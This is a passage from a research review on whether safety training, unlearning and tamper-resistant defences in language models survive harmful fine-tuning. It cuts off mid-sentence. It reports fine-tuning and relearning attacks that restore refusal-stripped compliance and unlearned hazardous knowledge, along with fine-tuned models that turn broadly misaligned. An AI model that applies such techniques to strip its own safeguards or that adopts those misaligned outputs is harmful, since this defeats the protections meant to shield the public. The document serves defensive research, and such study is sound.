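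Training on text that activates the right features isn't enough either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that caused misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The format may matter more than whether a machine wrote the text, because Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-voted answers had a larger effect than the highest-voted ones, but both had some.

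If overlap does help harmful training spread, representing a concept more cleanly might protect a model against accidental damage. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), cited by Vetter and colleagues, found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones. A toxicity direction with fewer close neighbours should then be harder to disturb by training on something else. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since a model's activations for a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmless or aligned its answers were afterwards. But a clean representation might not make deliberate damage any harder, because an attacker can train on toxic text directly.

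### Using the direction to block fine-tuning

A known direction also helps defenders monitor and counteract what a model learns during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed *persona vectors* to do this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method takes a plain-language description of a trait and automatically computes a mean difference for it. Developers can monitor how much of the trait a model acquires in fine-tuning by tracking movement along the vector, and can suppress the trait afterwards by subtracting the vector.

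Monitoring a model's features can give early warning. In OpenAI's experiments, a "toxic persona" feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones and sometimes revealed a problem before it appeared in the models' sampled answers. But a feature that shifts a lot during fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause misalignment. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that shifted most were no better than the others at producing misalignment when steered.

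Chen and colleagues also found that steering during training can prevent the unwanted change. Tice and colleagues count this among the best defences against emergent misalignment. Nadaf's version removed the persona directions from the activations at every step of fine-tuning, so that training could not use them. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made the answers more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

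The protection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That doesn't matter when the behaviour is bad advice, but a company that sells fine-tuning can't use a defence that might stop customers' legitimate training from working. Orgad and colleagues used a more selective method, removing a small set of weights linked to emergent misalignment before fine-tuning. This reduced broad misalignment while still letting the models learn the narrow task. Removing weights identified from one topic often protected against training on another. Removing weights linked to harmful answers in general gave no such protection, so complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment seem to depend on different parts of the network.

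Nadaf's defence worked when applied to the activations during training, but applying the same projection to the weight updates left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Three attempts to edit the finished weights also failed. In the clearest case, injecting the persona made the edited model misaligned at the same strength as before, and about 97% of the signal had re-formed inside the space the edit had cleared. All these results come from one model. If they hold more widely, a clean direction helps a defender who controls the training run but does little against someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

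### Recognition survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also restore compliance without changing the model's representation of harm much. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on just 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, the models complied with 97–98% of harmful requests about computer security. Yet probes on the late layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, with an AUROC above 0.97.

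The researchers trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the information was still there, though the model may have stored it differently. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model still represents harmfulness after learning to accept harmful requests. Fine-tuning apparently breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, and making the recognition clearer doesn't necessarily strengthen that link.

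A model can also be likely to begin with a refusal and still provide harmful content later in its answer. In another test, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on a different set of harmful examples and measured the probability that it would begin its answers with a refusal. That probability was above 90% for 32 requests, but 22 of those answers went on to provide harmful content. A direction that controls only the opening words would not account for the harmful content that follows.

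Fine-tuning on general harmful requests weakened one model's refusal to write malicious code more than fine-tuning on examples about code did. A provider that screens training data for one kind of harm could therefore let through data that causes another.

### Attacks on models with different pretraining

If clearer concepts make harmful fine-tuning take less training, models that have seen more harmful text should be easier to corrupt. *Deep Ignorance* includes a small test of this with two models trained by Maini and colleagues, one on unfiltered web text and one on text without toxic and harmful material. The test fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for five passes, or 1,218 steps. Each model then received 250 new requests, and a judge considered both whether it tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

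On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and they had no consistent advantage when other defences were added. They were much more vulnerable when the attacker put examples of compliance in the prompt. The models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

Tice and colleagues ran a similar test on four models whose pretraining data differed in its coverage of AI. The one trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs is the closest equivalent to Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained models. The researchers used rank-32 adapters to fine-tune all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Every model became misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected better than the others. Even the model trained on documents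 about well-behaved AIs, which had by far the lowest misalignment rate before fine-tuning, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

This result is evidence against a large effect of pretraining on vulnerability. It is in tension with the small-model experiment in which extra exposure to unacceptable behaviour made harmful fine-tuning spread further. But that experiment used artificial tasks, so both results could be right.

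Harmless fine-tuning, by contrast, generally left misalignment rates where safety training had put them. Tice and colleagues trained the same four models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If safety training had only covered up the models' earlier tendencies, those tendencies might have returned, including the higher misalignment rate of the model that had read about misbehaving AIs. Bringing them back evidently takes some training in a harmful direction. The multiple-choice questions came from data the models had already seen, so the test may have been gentler than fine-tuning on a customer's own data.

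Sam and colleagues come closest to comparing how clearly models represent harm with how well their safety lasts. After all the models were fine-tuned on harmless maths problems, their safety followed much the same pattern as before. With ordinary text generation, the most robust model was one trained on safety data from 20% of the way through pretraining. The model that separated harmful from harmless content most clearly had been trained on safety data from the start, and it was safest only when generating text with SafeBeam. Clearer separation didn't simply make safety more fragile, but it didn't reliably make it last longer either.

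### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary how cleanly a model represents a harmful propensity and then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring that propensity back. Changing the pretraining data isn't enough to answer the question, because it changes several things at once. A model trained on 4chan has a clearer concept of toxicity, but it has also had more training in producing toxic text, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it was trained on more text overall. If it turned toxic again after fewer examples, that extra training on toxic text could be the reason. Similarly, in Sam and colleagues' experiments, the models that started on safety data earlier were also trained on more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but this doesn't isolate the effect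 of representation.

The existing attacks are also poorly suited to measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to make a model behave harmfully. Tian and colleagues brought compliance close to 100% with only 300 examples. If one model starts complying after 20 examples and another after 100, a test with 300 will make them look equally vulnerable. The 1,218 steps in *Deep Ignorance* could have the same problem. A useful experiment would test each model at many points during fine-tuning and record how many examples it needed to reach a set level of harmful behaviour, while checking that it hadn't lost its other abilities.

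To separate the effect of representation from the effect of data, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model, one to represent toxicity more cleanly than the other, while keeping their toxicity and general ability equal. INSEP already does something similar for refusal without changing the pretraining data, but it gave almost no protection against 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning. We don't know whether it slowed the attack during the first few steps, and a harmful propensity such as toxicity might behave differently from refusal.

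## Does removed knowledge stay removed?

A removed propensity takes little fine-tuning to restore because the model can already do what the attacker wants. Knowledge should be harder to restore. If the weights no longer contain a fact, neither steering nor training on text that doesn't contain it can recover it, so an attacker has to supply it. But it is hard to remove a fact from the weights and to tell whether it is gone.

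Developers can suppress harmful knowledge after pretraining, keep it out of the pretraining data, suppress it during pretraining, or confine it to one part of the network and delete that part before release.

Many of the experiments measure knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, asks about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to ones that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* found that a model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer.

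### Scrambling the activations

The most common baseline for suppressing knowledge after pretraining came out with the same benchmark. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, trains a model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{hazardous}} \lVert \phi_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{ordinary}} \lVert \phi_\theta(t) - \phi_{\theta_0}(t) \rVert^2,$$

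where $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one layer, $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $u$ is a random direction of length one, $c$ sets how far along it to push, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term drives the activations for hazardous text towards a single meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. On a hazardous question, the later layers therefore receive something close to noise, and the model answers little better than chance.

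RMU needs only examples of hazardous and ordinary text, not a direction for the harmful concept. But if the two kinds of text had very similar activations, RMU's two loss terms would work against each other. Clearly separated activations should therefore help the defender at this stage.

Circuit breaking, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also scrambles activations, but without a fixed target. It trains low-rank adapters to turn the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones, while leaving the activations for harmless text alone. A later layer that relied on the old directions then receives no signal along them. The activations for harmful text often also become much longer, so a developer can tell from the activations when circuit breaking takes effect.

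Both methods hold up reasonably well against people who can only send prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, treated Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods, then attacked the results with prompts and with changes to the activations or weights. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and two of the treated ones:

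| Treatment | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, kept accuracy low (36% after the strongest attack), but the TAR model could hardly write fluent text.

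### Hidden or gone?

An attack that trains a model on hazardous documents might teach it the facts again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger tested the models on facts the attacker never had (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024).

They began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer (1948) only if the weights would have come out the same had the other answer been true. In symbols,

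$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and unlearned all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157.

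The retrained models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts left out of the retraining. This held for RMU and two other unlearning methods, as long as the model had learned the facts in pretraining and unlearning had done little damage to its other abilities. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than the share of accuracy, but most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

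They also point out that probes fail to read the unlearned knowledge from the activations of RMU models, although other attacks can recover it. So knowledge can remain in the weights after it disappears from the activations. If a developer can no longer find a concept with a probe, that is very weak evidence that an attacker can't recover it.

Failure to relearn is also weak evidence of removal if the model no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained about 27 points of accuracy, and the one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but their behaviour on ordinary text had already collapsed.

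### Why the knowledge comes back so quickly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the problem to the directions along which unlearning changes a model's activations. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the text to be forgotten and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along each. The first few account for most of the variation. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along these dominant directions, where a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of the change. The attack reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

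With some simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the change along direction $k$ an attack undoes:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of training steps and $a$ is a constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack has reversed only about 2%, and it would need a hundred times as many steps to catch up.

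Their remedy is to ignore the dominant directions when computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the model elsewhere. This helped very little on its own. After relearning, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for plain RMU and 57.6% for the original model. The remedy worked much better when combined with an existing technique that strips the dominant directions from the weight updates. That technique alone lowered accuracy to 50.5%, and the combination lowered it to 43.3%. With a different unlearning loss, the combination reached 31.6%, and general ability barely fell.

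These results suggest that the directions easiest for a defender to change are also the easiest for an attacker to change back, as the symmetry hypothesis predicts. But a dominant direction isn't necessarily clean, because variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, not how much that direction overlaps with those of other concepts.

Unlearning can also create a new weakness. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models whose activations had been redirected, as in RMU. Orthogonalizing their weights, the same kind of edit as abliteration, substantially restored the unlearned knowledge, as did fine-tuning and pruning. Fine-tuning on biology also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. Biology texts don't teach anyone to attack computers, so the method, like refusal, had probably hidden both subjects in much the same way, and undoing it for one exposed the other.

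Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning an unlearned model for an innocent purpose restores the removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data with no overlap with the forgotten content tends to bring that content back. In *Beyond Forgetting*, samples unrelated to the forgotten subjects did not. The amount of training may explain some of the difference. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an RMU-treated version of Qwen3.5, a much larger model, on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life sciences removed. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, not far below the original model's 83.2%.

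### Never teaching it

If the knowledge never enters the weights, there is nothing to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 papers on biology relevant to weapons. The stronger of two filters removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which let many of them back in. Running the term filter and the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

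The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they performed at chance on a test of dangerous biology knowledge. For the biology test, the researchers discarded the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant papers over about 10,000 steps, a much longer attack than most. The filtered models resisted it far better than models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text alone also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

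An attack of this length took only about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle, but the researchers think data might be. WMDP's documents and questions, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information, cost more than $200,000 to put together. However, nobody knows how much good data an attacker would need.

Filtering did fail as a defence when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave each model the abstract with the question. Filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology, while models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract. Combining the two defences therefore covered more attacks than either did alone, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Someone who can find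 the right paper may not need the model, although a model that can search and summarise could still save a novice a lot of work.

The researchers also tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong information, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to exploit cues in the questions.

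### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents takes out a lot of harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the training text but didn't train the model to predict them, and in the other they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

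At 1.8 billion weights, the model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. The model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, and the one with placeholders needed 13 times as many. The RMU model's loss started much higher than the other two models' but fell almost immediately.

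### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A filter doesn't have to waste the documents it catches. A method called DETER uses them to push the model away from what they teach. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, remove the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, from the pretraining data. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step on the most medical of the removed documents. In its simplest form, that step is

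$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's prediction loss on those documents, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient to make text more predictable. Moving along it, which is called gradient ascent, makes the text less predictable. The 49 or so steps in between repair any damage to the rest of the model.

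Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model to the loss of an unfiltered one. The figures are in millions of tokens:

| Method | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

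At 1 billion weights, recovering the removed knowledge took 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone, and the loss on general text barely changed. The advantage grew with model size, although the researchers used a weaker setting for DETER and a stricter token filter at the largest size, so the last column isn't quite comparable with the others. The protection is still thin, because two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. The attack eventually undid every method.

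A model's score just after knowledge is removed is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning will restore that knowledge. Before the attack, the billion-weight model treated with RMU did worse on medical questions than the DETER model, yet it recovered with one-fourteenth as much data. DETER normally keeps separate running averages of past gradients for its two kinds of training step. When the two kinds shared one set of averages in the smallest model, its loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But it took no more fine-tuning to recover than the version with separate averages, and its loss on biology rose by 25.6.

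In DETER, starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining generally made medical knowledge harder to recover than starting at the beginning, but in the 521-million-weight model the late start did more damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining a model hasn't yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppressing medical knowledge disturbs features the model needs elsewhere. They also suggest that larger models make this separation earlier. They haven't examined the models' activations to check, but if they are right, a clearer representation helps defenders who suppress knowledge during pretraining, just as it helps those who steer.

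### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

Filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* but failed after 0.10 million in DETER's experiments. The gap is so large that the two studies must have measured different things.

The most important difference is probably how the papers define recovery. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi compared average loss on medical papers, which a model can reduce by learning the papers' vocabulary and phrasing without learning any particular fact. Their unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, not on a collection of medical papers, so fine-tuning on those papers gives an attacker's model an advantage in style that the unfiltered model never had. Their results give this reading some support, since the DETER models stayed behind the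 filtered ones on medical questions even when the attack continued well past the point where both had matched the unfiltered model's loss on papers.

The reference models were also very different. The unfiltered model in DETER's comparison had a billion weights and had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so it can't have learned much medicine, and a filtered model had little to learn to match it. Medicine is also a broad subject, and traces of it appear across the web. The facts in WMDP-Bio are much more specialised, and fine-tuning can teach only those in the attacker's documents.

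A third experiment shows that filtering doesn't always look weak when recovery is measured by loss, because the setup also matters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with only 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they measured recovery by loss, but they used articles from the same source that the unfiltered model had learned from. A filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

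In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already been through filtering. RMU also seems to do better than filtering in their table, but the comparison shows only that RMU adds a little to filtering. It doesn't show that RMU can replace filtering, so it doesn't contradict the other studies.

### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and a document that slips through teaches the model whatever it contains. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the damage by giving biology its own place in the network. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small share of the weights in every layer and treats each training document according to its label:

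- For an article labelled as biology, training updates only the reserved weights.
- For some of the articles labelled as other subjects, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The third group will include some biology that nobody labelled, but much of what the model learns from it ends up in the reserved weights, because biology text produces the strongest updates there once those weights have begun to specialise. The researchers measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model did about as well on Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000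 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In an experiment on Wikipedia text, a model trained with gradient masking needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, seven times as many as after RMU. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science was equally resistant to relearning, but gradient masking kept more of those neighbouring subjects. Gradient masking needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance, and some of its resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse overall.

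Gradient masking has to start at the beginning of pretraining. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, applies a similar idea to a finished model, provided it is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It then trains the model so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router learns to send such text to them. The developer then deletes the new experts and cleans up what remains with a light round of RMU.

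For Qwen3.5, this lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues emphasise that deleting the experts changes MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points, but that compares the model with and without them. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, MMLU accuracy fell about 5 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of the MMLU loss was in biology and health.

What happens next depends on when the fine-tuning takes place. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after the same 250 million tokens of general instructions:

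| Treatment of Qwen3.5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, with the experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, with the experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues' headline result is in the last row, where a developer puts the hazardous experts back, fine-tunes the whole model, and deletes the experts again just before release. Whatever biology the model relearns goes mostly into those experts and is deleted with them. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the experts, so the row above applies to them, and accuracy there nearly doubles.

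The 63.0% nearly matches Qwen3.5's score after the deletion alone, before the RMU clean-up (62.9%). Intern-S2, another of the three models, scored 64.6% after fine-tuning and 64.3% after deletion alone. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have reversed all of RMU's effect and none of the deletion's. In the third, Gemma 4, part of RMU's effect survived, since it scored 55.7% after fine-tuning and 70.2% after deletion alone. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material. An attacker with relevant documents would probably recover more.

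Anyone with the weights can add or remove a direction, but separating harmful knowledge into experts gives the defender an advantage, because only someone who has the deleted experts can put them back. The developer can keep those experts, but they become very sensitive. Adding them to the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so an attacker who obtained a leaked copy could restore nearly all the removed knowledge. Releasing the model before deleting the experts would be just as bad.

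### Does exposure help with propensities and ignorance with knowledge?

*Deep Ignorance* conjectures that exposing a model to harmful text can help developers control how it tends to behave, while keeping harmful knowledge out of the model protects against misuse of that knowledge.

One reason to expect this is the amount of information an attacker has to provide. Settling a question with four equally likely answers takes two bits, so the 157 facts that Deeb and Roger held back amount to as much as 314 bits, and none of them can be worked out from the other 628. If those facts really were missing from the weights, an attacker would have to find and supply each one. Getting a model to comply with harmful requests takes far less information. Tian and colleagues' 300 examples raised compliance to 97–98% on requests that were not among the examples.

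The evidence on knowledge mostly agrees with the conjecture. Filtering outlasted unlearning or circuit breaking in every study that compared them separately. For propensities, pretraining on 4chan posts or on stories of misbehaving AIs led to better behaviour after further training, whereas filtering out toxic text gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning. However, these results come from different models under different attacks. Nobody seems to have filtered both toxicity and dangerous facts out of the same pretraining data and then tried to restore each.

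Rathi and Radford tested one part of the conjecture, whether a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

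Developers can therefore keep knowledge out of a model without losing control of it, although the method of filtering matters. Probes also distinguished medical tokens from others nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A model can thus have a readable representation of a subject while containing almost no knowledge of it. This favors defenders, because it allows detection and refusal while leaving attackers no facts to recover.

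A model that never learned to predict medical words can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar vocabulary. Rathi and Radford think toxicity is different because toxic text consists largely of words that the model has seen many times in other contexts. To recognise it, the model has to learn how people use those words to abuse each other.

The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, presumably because both subjects were unfamiliar to them. A developer who wanted a filtered model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous but answer questions about vaccines might find that it has trouble telling those apart too.

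The conjecture works less well when the facts are available elsewhere. When *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered models had a paper in the prompt, their ignorance no longer mattered, and preventing misuse depended only on their propensity to use the paper. Fine-tuning removes defences that target propensities most easily.

Skills don't fit neatly into either category. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP before using it, partly because some of its questions test skills instead of separate facts. A developer can withhold a fact that appears in only a few documents, but finding a flaw in a program draws on a general understanding of programming, which few developers would be willing to leave out.

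## Does tamper-resistant training hold against an attacker with the weights?

Fine-tuning quickly undoes both safety training and most unlearning. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to prevent this by training the model to withstand further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that this approach is promising but hard to make robust.

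*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) measures resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs to reach a chosen level of harm. It also requires the model to keep its abilities, resist training on harmful examples that the developer never used, and remain trainable on harmless tasks. Without such conditions the problem is trivial, because filling the weights with noise would stop any attack.

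### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, rehearses the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has some safeguard and minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

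where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low if the attacked model is still safe. The second is low if the model that the developer will release still predicts ordinary text well and keeps its activations on that text. Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term.

In each round, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps and checks how safe the copy is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy should be safer after fine-tuning. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of 64 steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights and applies the copy's gradient directly to the original.

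The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make harmful text hard for the attacked model to predict, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of the simulated attack. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible tokens eventually blocked the whole attack. For refusals, they used DPO to make the attacked model more likely to refuse.

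Neither term mentions the activations for harmful text. TAR can therefore keep the harmful representation or wreck it, whichever leaves the attacked model safer.

On Llama-3-8B, TAR protected knowledge much better than it protected refusal. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy on WMDP-Bio averaged 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU, compared with 70.5% for the original model. After five attacks on refusal, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety training. That fits the earlier evidence that propensities are easier to restore than knowledge, but the refusal version was also trained for only 100 rounds, compared with 750 for the knowledge version. The knowledge version lost about 10.6 points of accuracy on unrelated subjects, and it was less reliable against low-rank adapters and some learning rates not used in training.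 By comparison, data filtering resisted fine-tuning for about 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

*Booster* (2024) uses a much cheaper rehearsal of a single step. It penalises the amount by which that step would improve the model's predictions of harmful answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx s\,\lVert g\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, $g$ is its gradient and $s$ is the size of the step. The approximation shows what the penalty does, which is to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights. An attacker should make slow progress at first, but nothing in the penalty keeps the ground flat further away.

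### Turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati and colleagues argue that defences fail because they leave the harmful representation in place for fine-tuning to pick up again. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the prediction loss on harmless text and $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term is subtracted. The middle term measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise at each layer. RMU instead pushes these activations towards one fixed vector.

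The researchers tested the noise term's contribution by comparing RepNoise with a version that lacked it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers at the highest of three learning rates. A classifier then scored the model's answers for harmfulness. The undefended model scored 0.73, the version without the noise term 0.77, and RepNoise 0.12.

In a similar test on toxicity, fine-tuning on 351 examples raised the undefended model's toxicity score from 0.24 to 0.71. RepNoise without its noise term scored a perfect 0.00 before the attack but 0.78 after it. With the noise term, the score fell from 0.17 to 0.07.

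This comparison comes fairly close to the missing experiment on representation and fine-tuning, since the two defences differ mainly in whether they scramble the activations. But RepNoise is meant to destroy the representation rather than just make it somewhat less clean, and it also seems to make the model worse at producing toxic text in the first place.

Scrambling would also weaken a provider's ability to detect harmful text. Probes detected such text less accurately in the RepNoise model than in the original. Harmful fine-tuning didn't make the probes more accurate in either model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack teaches a model nothing new about harm and only uses information the model already has.

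The protection also depended on changing the early layers. When the researchers froze roughly the first third of the network during RepNoise training, even a mild attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when every layer could change. Without its noise term, RepNoise mostly changed the last layers.

RepNoise's main weakness is that its protection is narrow. Training with RepNoise on harmful questions gave no protection against fine-tuning on toxic text, and fine-tuning on a different set of harmful questions broke it. Higher learning rates and more data could also defeat it. RepNoise apparently doesn't remove a single representation of harm that all these attacks share.

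### Making harmful training backfire

A developer can also let the attack succeed but make the resulting model useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM, whose central term is

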